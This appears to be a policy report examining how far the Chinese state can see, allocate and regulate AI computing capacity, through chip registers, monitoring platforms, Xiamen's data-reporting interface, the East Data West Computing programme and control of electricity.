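# China's capacity to oversee its own AI computing power

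## What would it mean for China to oversee its own AI computing power?

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of chips to carry out calculations. AI developers train a model on thousands of AI chips (processors built for parallel arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line) and run it for users on thousands more. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China is now building data centres around chips that its own companies design and make. The more of these chips China makes, the less any foreign government can influence Chinese AI by withholding chips. Governing that computing power would then depend largely on what the Chinese state knows about the chips on its territory and what it can make their owners do.

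### The case for governing AI through compute

The standard case for compute governance, made by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, rests on the fact that chips are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI, are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate. They argue that large AI computing sites are detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, in a building that usually shows up on satellite images. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can disconnect an unwanted user, and a chip at work on one job cannot do another at the same time. Officials can count chips and look up how fast each one runs, and very few firms make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre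 GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on machines for printing the finest circuits that only the Dutch firm ASML could build. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared this concentration with nuclear technology. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

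Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector who has found a data centre still doesn't know whether its machines are training a language model or forecasting the weather, and that some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little compute. Finding the chips is still a first step. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a government can be confident that nobody is developing dangerous AI in secret if it has accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that they are being used for something else.

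The supply chain could also become less concentrated, as Sastry and colleagues warned, and China's chip programme is an attempt to make that happen. The programme could be read as putting Chinese AI beyond governance or as moving its governance to Beijing. On the first reading, outsiders lose the leverage they had when a few firms in the United States and allied countries controlled the supply. Belfield's plan for an international regime rewards members with access to advanced chips, which would matter little to a state with its own supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a limited time for building controls into the chips themselves: engineers would need 18 months to four years to develop the controls, and chips containing them would take roughly four more years to become widespread. By then, manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for anyone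 to impose them. On the second reading, Beijing can oversee home-made chips itself. Huawei chips draw power and occupy racks just as Nvidia chips do, and Chinese officials can count them just as easily. Any state with the chips on its soil could adopt the domestic measures that Belfield proposes (advance notice of large training runs, audits of data centres, no chips for companies that refuse). With the factories in China too, Beijing would also gain power over chip production, which it never had with Nvidia.

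### Four abilities

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. To judge a particular state, it helps to treat rule-writing as a separate, fourth ability. The state must be able to see where the chips are and who uses them. It must be able to direct computing capacity to chosen regions, companies or purposes. It must be able to write rules that depend on the amount of computing power used, so that a developer who trains a very large model has duties that a small laboratory does not. And it must be able to enforce those rules on people who do not want to follow them.

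A state can have some of these without the others. A ministry might hold a complete register of data centres without knowing anything about the jobs running inside them, or steer construction through land and electricity permits without having any say over what a tenant trains. The European Union has a rule that depends on the amount of compute, but Ansari points out that regulators there rely on figures developers report themselves, and that no authority in the EU, the United States or Britain has an independent technical means of checking them.

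### How to count training compute

The amount in such rules is usually training compute, the total number of operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, give the formula for estimating it from hardware:

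**training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time**

Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If the run took 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and the chips delivered 40% of their peak, it used 16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues put the real figure at about 4 × 10^25.

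The term that is hard to determine is utilisation, which here means model FLOP utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training calculation. Operators often quote "GPU utilisation", a higher figure that measures the share of time in which a chip is busy at all. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish, so developers typically get between 20% and 60% of the peak. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the dates of the run above, but not the utilisation, could only narrow the total to between 2.5 and 7.6 × 10^25. An inspector could also estimate the total without hardware records by multiplying the number of parameters in the model (its adjustable internal numbers) by the number of pieces of text it trained on, and then by six, but those figures have to come from the developer. An inspector with both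 estimates can check one against the other.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under extra legal duties. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and Belfield found the same approach in a draft AI law for China. Erben and colleagues defend training compute as the best proxy for a model's capabilities available to regulators before its release. Developers can estimate it before training starts, a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model, and because it tracks cost, a threshold based on it applies to the richest developers. But they think the proxy is getting worse. In one of their examples, developers refined an already trained 405-billion-parameter model with about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, and its average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Newer models also gain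 ability by calculating for longer when they answer a question, which doesn't count as training compute.

### Which bodies hold which powers

No single Chinese agency is in charge of compute. The closest is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, which has great influence over funding. It runs East Data West Computing, a programme begun in 2022 to concentrate data centres in eight hub regions and move work from the crowded east to the energy-rich west. It also runs the programme's successor, the national integrated computing network. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though they never announced this. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the bureaucracy written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, Sheehan cannot tell how well the coordination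 works. The National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023 (Fan, 2023, *New data governance regulator unveiled*), is under the NDRC. Its main job is to get data used in the economy, but it also operates a platform for monitoring computing centres and dispatching work among them.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) also has a claim to oversee computing power. It licenses telecoms companies, sets technical standards through subordinate institutes, and keeps a separate register of computing centres. It is also building its own network. Its action plan for interconnecting computing power, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to link the country's public computing capacity on common standards by 2028. The plan cites both an NDRC programme and an MIIT programme as its mandate, so two parts of the government are connecting some of the same equipment.

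The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI models rather than the hardware they run on. It wrote the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and it runs the filing procedure through which companies register these systems. The CAC is both a Communist Party organ and a state regulator, and Cory (2026) argues in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that outsiders cannot reliably tell which role it is acting in when it makes a given decision. Cory describes the CAC as responsible for security and the National Data Administration as responsible for development, with security taking priority when the two conflict. For most of its time as an AI regulator, the CAC has understood security to mean political content, but Sheehan sees its attention widening over the past two years or so to cyberattacks, AI agents and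 even loss of human control. The commerce ministry handles export controls.

Provinces and cities do much of the work of oversight. When MIIT wanted a survey of computing resources for 2024, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization passed the order on to local companies and gave them one week to register every centre above 100 standard racks, or 250 kilowatts (*上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). The commission's plan for this year's energy inspections, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), covers sites above 800 racks. Local governments also invest in and promote computing, and those competing for data centres have reasons to regulate them leniently. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in vouchers for computing time, and has set up a 3-billion-yuan industry fund (Lian, 2026).

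Chinese law would do little to hold Beijing back. Cory complains that Chinese data law places obligations only on companies, which must classify and protect data and seek approval, while no independent court can review what the state does. Divided responsibility is the likelier obstacle. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least nine Chinese bodies with a stake in advanced AI, including the CAC, MIIT and the NDRC, and finds that none has a clear mandate to evaluate its risks. It makes much the same criticism of Washington.

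### How much computing power China has

China publishes a statistic called intelligent computing capacity, the combined peak speed of the AI chips in the country. It is measured in EFLOPS, or billions of billions (10^18) of operations per second. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure for the end of 2025 as 1,590 EFLOPS, the second-largest total in the world. The Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports MIIT's count for the end of March 2026. MIIT's count reached 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June, 177% more than a year earlier. Its new five-year plan for the sector sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, about four and a half times the June figure. The June figure and the 2030 target are both from China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale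 surges* (2026).

The 1,590 EFLOPS total comes from the National Data Administration and the 2,185 EFLOPS total from MIIT, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of six months of growth. At an industry fair in August, the head of a state data institute gave a third total, also for the end of June, of 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS), 50.9% above the end of 2025, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). That matches the increase from the National Data Administration's 1,590, so the institute is probably continuing that series while MIIT keeps another. The two June totals differ by 215 EFLOPS, roughly the peak speed of 200,000 H100s.

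The definition behind these numbers goes back to MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which divides computing power into general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity. It describes intelligent computing centres as facilities that combine ordinary processors with GPUs and other specialised chips to train and run AI. Xinhua, in *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026), and Gao, in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026), both mark the recent totals "FP16", meaning speed at 16-bit precision. Precision matters because a chip does roughly twice as many operations per second each time the numbers it handles are half as long. The Shenzhen municipal government's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）* measures general computing at 32 bits, intelligent computing at 16 and supercomputing at 64, so adding the three together would mix units. Older targets are hard to compare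 with the recent totals because MIIT named no precision in its definitions. In 2023 the ministry wanted 300 EFLOPS of all kinds by 2025, 35% of it intelligent, or 105 EFLOPS. The reported intelligent capacity was fifteen times that. Construction has been very fast, but some of the difference may come from how capacity was counted.

This equipment uses a lot of space and electricity. At the end of 2025, China had more than 13.73 million standard racks in use, for ordinary computing as well as AI, and 42 clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips each. Computing facilities used 170 billion kilowatt-hours that year, about 1.6% of China's electricity, according to China Electronics News (2026).

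Peak speed is still a poor guide to what developers can do with the chips. At 2,185 EFLOPS, the whole country could in theory finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, in under 13 hours. No developer could come near that. Incomplete utilisation alone would stretch the time to between 21 and 64 hours, and the chips are not in one place. Training a large foundation model takes a cluster of about ten thousand chips with a speed measured in EFLOPS, according to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of AI computing centres by MIIT's research academy. Centres of a few hundred PFLOPS are good for adapting and running models. CAICT also found that some centres carry far heavier loads than others, and that those built by local governments and state investment companies have the most room to improve.

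## How much can Beijing see of the computing capacity on its territory?

Chinese officials learn about data centres mostly from the companies that run them. Companies fill in forms when a ministry asks, and a growing number also send data automatically from their own systems. The forms cover almost every site large enough to matter, but they describe each site only on a single date. The automatic reports can arrive daily with hourly readings, but they cover only part of the country's capacity. It is unclear whether that part includes the clusters where the leading AI companies train their models.

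### The register and the national survey

MIIT's register, which covers centres with at least 100 standard racks, reaches the most sites. It is part of the China Computing Power Platform, and companies must enter each centre separately and update existing entries, as the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told local firms in January 2025. One hundred racks have enough power for about 200 Nvidia H100 chips, based on figures from Sastry and colleagues. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 80 times as many, so any single site that could train a large model is far above the threshold. But the threshold is based on racks and power, so a site can also meet it with ordinary servers and no AI chips.

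Three months later, companies in Shanghai had to fill in another form, this time for a national survey of computing power ordered jointly by the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration. The Shanghai commission gave them five days to report each site's capacity, investment, energy efficiency, share of green electricity, number of chips and proportion of Chinese chips, as of midnight on 31 March 2025. The survey included sites that were under construction or still being planned, so the three agencies learned about some capacity before it was in operation. The items the commission listed did not cover who used the chips or for what.

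All of this is self-reported. The commission asked for two stamped paper copies and a USB stick, made each company responsible for its own figures, and promised to trace bad data to its source. It also forbade anyone to leak or sell the results.

Energy inspections give officials a partial check on the forms. MIIT wants local inspectors to cover, in principle, all computing facilities during 2026 and 2027, alongside steelworks, refineries and cement plants, according to China Electronics News. The inspectors enforce limits on energy use and do not count chips. However, they can read a site's electricity consumption from a meter without relying on the company's form, and that consumption sets an upper limit on the number of chips the site can be running. Shanghai's threshold for these inspections is 800 racks, or roughly 1,600 H100s by the same arithmetic, so some smaller sites must register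 but may never get an energy inspection.

### Automated monitoring

A survey like the one in 2025 goes out of date quickly. Intelligent computing capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, so well over half of the capacity in use that month had come online after the survey date. The survey forms will have listed some of it as planned or unfinished, but those plans may have changed since.

In January 2026 MIIT ordered a move to continuous data collection. The ministry wants automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provinces and at "key computing companies" by the end of 2026, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Provinces and companies are to join in two batches through the China Computing Power Platform, and the order also calls for procedures to check the quality of their data. The reports on the order, including one by Li (2026) in the *Securities Daily*, do not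 name the key companies.

MIIT's academy CAICT has been building the platform with industry partners since 2017, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026), which cites Chinese media. Computing centres report to provincial platforms, which feed the national one. The national platform also has a "computing supermarket", where more than 200 providers offer over 2,000 products to some 10,000 registered companies, the financial news service Cailian Press (2026) reported in September. This gives providers with spare chips, though not companies that need all their chips themselves, a commercial reason to connect, which may bring in more data than an order alone would.

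### Computing identifiers

MIIT is also issuing computing identifiers, codes that label capacity offered on the network. Its interconnection plan calls for each code to record a resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. Providers receive codes for pools of capacity rather than individual chips, so one code could cover ten chips or ten thousand. The scheme also extends to virtual machines, software containers and programming interfaces.

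The codes come from a system of nodes that MIIT set out in February 2026. A national node already exists. Below it are regional nodes, and nodes for particular industries that connect to the regional ones. MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes by September, China Daily reported. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026), the construction plan for these nodes, requires a provider to register with the regional node's service centre, receive an identifier, and file it with the national node before selling capacity through the network. Companies that resell or dispatch other people's capacity must register too.

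Each regional node has six core systems. Four handle ordinary business: a service centre where customers place requests, a system that connects providers' resources, another that matches customers with chips and network routes, and general cybersecurity. The local communications administration, MIIT's arm in the province, builds the other two because it uses them to carry out its regulatory duties. One issues and manages the identifiers. The other monitors operational security. It collects real-time information from chip owners, trading platforms, dispatchers and companies that sell applications, through gateways that read the identifiers. The regional nodes pass monitoring data to the national node.

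On paper this is the most intrusive of the state's tools, because it is the only one designed to follow capacity from the owner through any resellers to the application. A regulator could see, for example, that a cloud company had bought capacity in Inner Mongolia and was reselling it as an AI service in Shanghai. How much the regulator would learn about the service depends on what the gateways collect. The construction plan describes that only as "business information", which could mean little more than who sold how much to whom.

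### One city's reporting interface

Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province, has published a technical specification, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (November 2025), for the interface through which its computing centres must send data to the city's computing dispatch platform. Operators encrypt and digitally sign each report so that the platform can check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. The reports contain the following data.

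| Subject | What the operator reports |
|---|---|
| Resource pools | An ID and a name for each pool of machines |
| Servers | An ID and name for each server, its pool, its processors and memory; for storage servers, their capacity |
| AI chips ("cards") | An ID for each card, the server it sits in, its brand, model and peak speed |
| Customers | Company name, legal identity code (the unified social credit code) and one of 20 industry classes |
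| Daily use | Capacity leased to each customer that day, split into domestic and Nvidia |
| Trade | Capacity sold and unsold, number of customers, new customers that month |
| Current status | Shares of GPUs, processors, memory and storage allocated to customers |
| Hourly use | For each customer, 24 readings a day of how busy the GPUs, GPU memory, processors, main memory, storage and network are |
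| Contracts | Number, customer, amount, dates, a code for the field of use, a description, and uploaded files |

The inventory of cards is as detailed as compute governance advocates could ask for. An official can count the Huawei and Nvidia cards in a building, add up their peak speed, and notice when a card moves from one server to another. Peak speed is the least reliable of these fields, because the specification does not set a precision and operators must report the top of any range a manufacturer gives. An operator who entered a chip's 8-bit speed would report twice the 16-bit figure that national statistics use.

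The identity code may matter even more than the card list. Every company in China has one, and it is the same at every data centre. A developer who rented a modest number of chips from each of five centres in Xiamen would look unremarkable to each operator, but an official who sorted the city's reports by identity code would see the total. The split between domestic and Nvidia capacity would also show which customers have moved to Chinese chips.

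Officials can infer something about the type of work from the hourly readings. In one of the specification's examples, which use invented data to show programmers the format, a customer's GPU utilisation is 48% at five in the morning, 95% at ten and 45% at midnight. A service used by office workers might produce this pattern. A large training run would normally keep its chips busy day and night for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. An official who saw a software company lease thousands of chips for three months and run them at a steady 90% would have good reason to suspect a training run and could call the company to ask.

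It would only be a suspicion, since a long scientific simulation, or a model processing a backlog of documents overnight, could produce the same flat line. There is no field for a model's name, size, training data or CAC filing number. Operators must assign each contract one of 13 codes for its field of use, but these cover sectors such as smart transport, smart medicine and smart agriculture, and none is for training a general-purpose model. The description or the uploaded contract might mention such training, if the customer told the operator about it.

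The specification has other gaps that matter for training. It assigns cards to servers and servers to pools, but no field connects a customer to particular cards. In a centre with several pools, an official could not tell from these data whether a customer's thousand chips form one tightly linked cluster, suitable for training a large model, or are scattered among other tenants' machines. There is also no field for the company that ends up using the capacity if the customer sublets it. The current "GPU usage rate" measures how much capacity has been leased, so an operator that has leased out 50 of its 100 PFLOPS has a rate of 50% even if every leased chip is idle. Only the hourly readings show whether the chips are working, and GPU utilisation alone is not enough to calculate how much training they have done.

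Xiamen's specification applies to one city, and other places may collect less. Its example code uses the names "Baidu resource pool" and "Baidu GPU server", so the drafters evidently had large cloud operators in mind, though these placeholders don't prove that Baidu submits reports. Every report must also label the type of resource pool, and the only permitted value is "public".

### How much of the country is connected

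The National Data Administration reports that its monitoring and scheduling platform had connected 1.37 million of China's 1.88 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity, or about 72%, by the end of March 2026 (CGTN, 2026).

By the end of July, the share that the platform monitored had fallen to about 59%. An official of the administration said at an industry fair on 29 August that the platform covered 1.45 million of the country's 2.45 million PFLOPS, as Gao and Xiang (2026) reported in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*. National capacity had grown by 570,000 PFLOPS in four months, but monitored capacity had grown by only 80,000. Unmonitored capacity had therefore roughly doubled, from about 510,000 to a million PFLOPS. A million PFLOPS is the peak speed of about a million H100s, or some 60 clusters of the size that trained Llama 3.1 405B.

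Part of the drop in coverage could come from the way officials count. But the platform's share would still have fallen, to 66%, if measured against MIIT's lower total for the end of June.

Much of the unmonitored capacity is in the regions where the state has concentrated its planning. The same official said that the eight hub regions of East Data West Computing, together with three zones for coordinating computing and electricity, hold more than 85% of the national total. That leaves at most 370,000 PFLOPS outside them, so at least 600,000 PFLOPS of unmonitored capacity must be inside. Operators probably haven't connected some of it yet because it is so new. The rest may belong to companies that don't have to connect or see no benefit in doing so.

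The platform is unfinished. Officials still called it a "test and verification" platform in late August, when more than 20 organisations that dispatch computing work joined it, according to Eastmoney's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). One of them was the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed marketplace that brings together 250,000 GPU cards, according to the technology outlet TMTPost (2026). New members on that scale could raise the monitored share again. In November CCTV reported a new national total of 3.1 million PFLOPS, again from the National Data Administration, but did not report what share was monitored. It described the figure as total computing power, so it may include ordinary servers and is a poor basis for estimating coverage.

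### MIIT's claim of nationwide monitoring

Two weeks after the 59% figure came out, MIIT announced at a conference in Langfang, near Beijing, that the China Computing Power Platform had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring" of computing power nationwide. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, explained that the platform had linked up with the platforms of all 31 provinces, Xinhua reported. A year earlier, it had connected ten.

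The two statements can both be true because they describe different platforms and use different measures. The National Data Administration gave a share of capacity, while MIIT counted provinces. A province is connected once its platform exchanges data with the national one, even if only a few of the province's centres report to it. MIIT did not give a share of chips, racks or PFLOPS, so its claim establishes that the reporting channels exist but gives little indication of how much capacity is reported through them.

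MIIT's own order gives another reason for caution. In January the ministry set itself the goals of monitoring the provinces and the key computing companies by the end of 2026. The September announcement covered the provinces but not the companies. He's wording was also careful, since he said the system makes it *possible* to establish how much computing power the country has, perceive its state and monitor its operation. Xinhua's report lists unclear inventories and out-of-date monitoring among the problems of recent years. Xinhua also reported that a State Council meeting shortly before the conference had called for stronger monitoring and scheduling of computing resources, so China's cabinet evidently considered the work unfinished.

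Connection to local computing platforms is also partly voluntary. In June 2026 Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration invited companies to become "ecosystem partners" of the city's computing platforms. Suppliers who applied had to promise to connect their capacity and report its type and scale. In return the city offered introductions to customers, recommendations and, for some, money. The need to recruit partners suggests that officials cannot simply order every operator to connect.

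The September claim most plausibly means that MIIT can now obtain some automated data from every province, covering an unknown share of the chips there. That is a real improvement on the yearly forms, but it falls well short of tracking all the country's AI chips in real time.

### The AI companies' own clusters

For AI governance, the most important chips are those that train the most capable models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek own many of these chips in China or have exclusive use of them. It is unclear whether these companies report their in-house clusters to either national platform. Neither the announcements about the platforms nor the reports on MIIT's January order name them. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance run large cloud businesses, which makes them obvious candidates for a list of "key computing companies". If they are on it, how much of their capacity Beijing can see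 still depends largely on whether they must report all their chips or only those they rent out.

The interconnection plan and its identifiers appear to leave out in-house clusters. The plan applies to "public" computing power, which the context suggests means capacity offered to others, whoever owns it. MIIT wants to connect the public computing resources of the country's leading computing companies by the end of 2026. According to MIIT's official explanation, the plan should address idle chips, customers who cannot find capacity, and machines of different makes that cannot work together. A company that keeps its own cluster busy has none of these problems. Under such rules, Alibaba would report the chips its cloud customers rent but could leave out those it uses to train its own models. If it moved ten thousand chips from rental to training, it could stop reporting them. DeepSeek might be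 covered only through the programming interface it uses to sell access to its models, and an identifier for that interface would reveal nothing about its training cluster.

The older tools have no such limit. MIIT's register applies to any computing centre above 100 racks. The 2025 survey, at least as Shanghai ran it, covered all general and AI computing infrastructure in the city, and the commission addressed it to cloud companies among others. If the companies complied, officials should know where the big developers' clusters are, how many chips they held in March 2025 and how many of those were Chinese. Energy inspectors can visit the clusters like any other large site. The state therefore probably has good information on where these clusters are and how big they are, but much less on what happens inside them.

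Extending a system like Xiamen's to in-house clusters would give officials limited information about how the clusters are used. The system's most revealing data are about customers, and a developer running its own models on its own chips has no outside customers. It would report a long list of cards and, at most, itself as the only customer, with GPU utilisation that stays high all year. To learn when one training run ended and the next began, officials would need data on individual jobs, which Xiamen does not collect from anyone.

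### Two agencies, two systems

Much of this system is duplicated because two agencies got involved in computing power for different reasons. MIIT did so as the telecoms regulator, and CAICT began work on the China Computing Power Platform six years before the National Data Administration existed. Under the interconnection plan, local authorities must treat it as a way to modernise telecoms regulation. The National Data Administration got its task from a 2023 policy on building the national integrated computing network. It and the NDRC need to know where capacity is free so that they can plan new hubs and, eventually, send work to them. Neither agency could easily give up its system without also giving up its claim to authority over the sector.

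Because of the overlap, Shanghai's companies had to report to the same municipal commission twice in four months, in January 2025 for MIIT's register and in April for the joint survey. The city also runs two platforms, one for monitoring and scheduling computing power under the National Data Administration's system and one for interconnection in the Yangtze Delta under MIIT's. The two local authorities issued a joint call for partners that listed a separate telephone number for each platform. The overlap also leaves Beijing with two national totals that do not match and two measures of coverage that nobody can compare. One possible benefit is that each agency could check its figures against the other's if both systems held complete data. The joint survey of 2025 suggests that the agencies can cooperate when they want to.

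Common standards could remove some of the duplication. In January 2026 China began work on 12 national standards for the integrated computing network. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists them in *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026). One draft sets requirements for the interfaces through which centres send monitoring data, and another gives guidelines for the monitoring and scheduling platform. A third covers the measurement of computing power and efficiency, and a fourth covers metering and billing. Others cover the pooling of AI chips, network connections, resource scheduling and security.

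The interface and measurement drafts matter most for oversight. If every city used the same fields, officials in Beijing could use a company's identity code to add up its leases across the country, as Xiamen's officials can within their city. The totals would be comparable across the country if every operator measured speed at the same precision. Whether the standards achieve this depends on details still in draft. In April more than 60 experts met in Beijing to review two of the drafts, on pooling and network connection. China Mobile's research institute and a company from Jiangsu had led the drafting.

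SESEC expects European firms will have to comply with the standards to enter the market. But the standards appear to be voluntary, because all 12 project numbers contain the letter Z, which marks technical guidance documents in China's system. Officials could still make compliance a condition of receiving subsidies or connecting to the platform.

The standards would not merge the two systems either. The national committee on data standards, which works in the National Data Administration's field, is in charge of them, and the drafts are for that agency's network. MIIT has its own identifiers and its own rules for connecting to its nodes. Its chief engineer said at the September conference that the ministry would speed up work on a separate guide to computing power standards.

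## Can the state decide where computing capacity is built and who gets it?

The Chinese state has strong control over where companies build data centres, because every large one needs project approval, land and a great deal of electricity, and government bodies or state-owned companies control all three. The state has much less control over who uses the chips once a data centre is running. At the end of 2025, the national platform could send work to only about 7% of China's AI computing capacity, and the best-known developers of leading models are private companies that decide for themselves how to use their chips.

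### East Data West Computing

East Data West Computing is China's fourth project for moving a resource between regions, after those for water, electricity and gas. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) traces it to an NDRC paper of March 2020. The NDRC formally proposed the programme in May 2021 and launched it on 17 February 2022. The programme has eight hub regions, within which planners designated ten clusters for large data centres. They chose the hubs for their energy supply, industry, market maturity and climate, according to *From scale to strength* (Sun, 2026).

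Hanso also lists companies that have invested in each hub. They include the three state-owned telecoms carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom.

| Hub region | Clusters | Carriers listed | Some private investors listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Telecom, Unicom | Alibaba |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze Delta, Wuhu | Mobile, Telecom, Unicom | Huawei, ByteDance |
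| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan | Telecom, Unicom | Baidu, ByteDance |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Mobile, Telecom | CloudWalk |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Mobile, Telecom | Huawei, Tencent |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Mobile, Telecom, Unicom | Huawei |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Mobile | none |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | none | Tencent, Baidu, Amazon Web Services |

Efficiency rules set a minimum standard for new sites. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling and other overheads used no power. In 2022 the programme required a PUE below 1.25 in eastern data centres and below 1.2 in western ones. The national average had been 1.5 the year before. Most of the industry still misses those limits. The China Securities Journal reported in *算得快更要用得好*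 (2025) that the average was 1.42 in mid-2025, and CCPIT reported that even the largest facilities averaged 1.34 at the end of that year.

The other inducement is money. Direct investment in the eight hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024, and the head of the National Data Administration said it had led to more than 200 billion yuan of spending in all. The central budget and very long-term government bonds help pay for the wider data infrastructure. Local governments add subsidies, and those in the west can also offer cheap land and power.

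Cities turn the national goals into their own rules. Chongqing's plan for becoming a computing hub, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), promises stricter energy reviews of new data centres and sets them targets of 80% green power and a PUE of 1.2 by 2027. But cities outside the hubs also compete for data centres. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, offers computing subsidies and electricity rebates (Zhang and Xu, 2026), and has a 2-billion-yuan fund that gives priority to power and computing infrastructure. In Xinjiang, which was not among the original hubs, a state-run economic and paramilitary organisation already had 37 data centres in 2025 and was building ten more.

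### How much of the concentration is due to the programme

People's Daily (2026) reported that the eight hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity by the end of March 2026. Qingyang, a city in Gansu, is the clearest case of the programme creating capacity where there was little or none. It had no data centres of any size in 2021. At the end of 2025 it had more than 110,000 PFLOPS, and it plans to start 22 more buildings in 2026 and pass 200,000 PFLOPS.

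Guizhou nearly tripled its computing power in 2025, to more than 150 EFLOPS, over 90% of it for AI, according to China Daily (2026). Hohhot has more than 125 EFLOPS, 96% of it for AI, Lian reported. These two places and Qingyang, all far from the coast, have roughly 365 EFLOPS of AI capacity, or 23% of the national total at the end of 2025. The estimate is rough because local governments don't always state the precision at which they measure speed.

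The 80% figure probably overstates the programme's effect. Three of the hubs surround the largest cities in the east, so a company can build in a hub without going west. Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centres that serve Huawei, JD.com and others, as Xinhua reported in *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). Companies had good reason to build there even without the programme, because Beijing's internet companies need fast responses. Guizhou also had a data centre before the programme began, which China Telecom was already running in 2020.

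In August 2025, the head of the National Data Administration said the hubs accounted for over 60% of new capacity, according to China Daily (2025). Either construction shifted sharply towards the hubs over the following months, or officials changed what they were counting.

A proper estimate would compare the hubs with similar regions that the planners passed over. Dong, Dong and Ma (2026) treated the programme as a natural experiment, using data on listed Chinese companies from 2014 to 2023. They found that companies used more data, but we can infer little from that about where anyone built computing capacity. The programme probably explains most of Qingyang's growth and some of the growth in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, it may have done little more than relabel places where companies would have built anyway.

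### Electricity as a lever

A data centre needs either a grid connection or a power plant of its own, and state-owned companies run almost all of China's grid. Internet data services used 44% more electricity in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while national consumption rose by 5.2%, according to Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure*.

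MIIT ordered its energy inspections of computing facilities on 11 May 2026. They enforce both efficiency standards and consumption limits. In Shanghai, inspectors also check whether a site's motors, transformers, fans and pumps meet the standards for that equipment, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization. The inspections give officials some control over data centres that are already running, whereas project reviews apply only before construction.

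The government also uses electricity as a reward. Later in May, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration gave computing facilities priority for direct connections to renewable power plants. A 500-megawatt solar farm in Zhongwei, run by the state-owned company Datang, had begun supplying a computing park that month over four dedicated lines that bypass the public grid. People's Daily put its output at 970 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 110 megawatts. Based on chip power figures from Sastry and colleagues, that could run about 70,000 H100s, including cooling, at a PUE of 1.2. MIIT is also selecting facilities to become "zero-carbon" sites, partly based on how much of their non-fossil electricity officials can physically trace to its source, according to China Electronics News.

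Controlling electricity is a powerful but crude way to govern AI. Officials could stop a large model from being trained by cutting off a data centre's power, but this would also stop the work of all the site's other tenants. Efficiency limits restrict only how much electricity a site wastes, so a very efficient data centre could train a dangerous model while meeting every energy rule. Officials could more easily use electricity to delay a new cluster or to threaten a company that ignored other orders.

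### The overbuilding of 2023 to 2025

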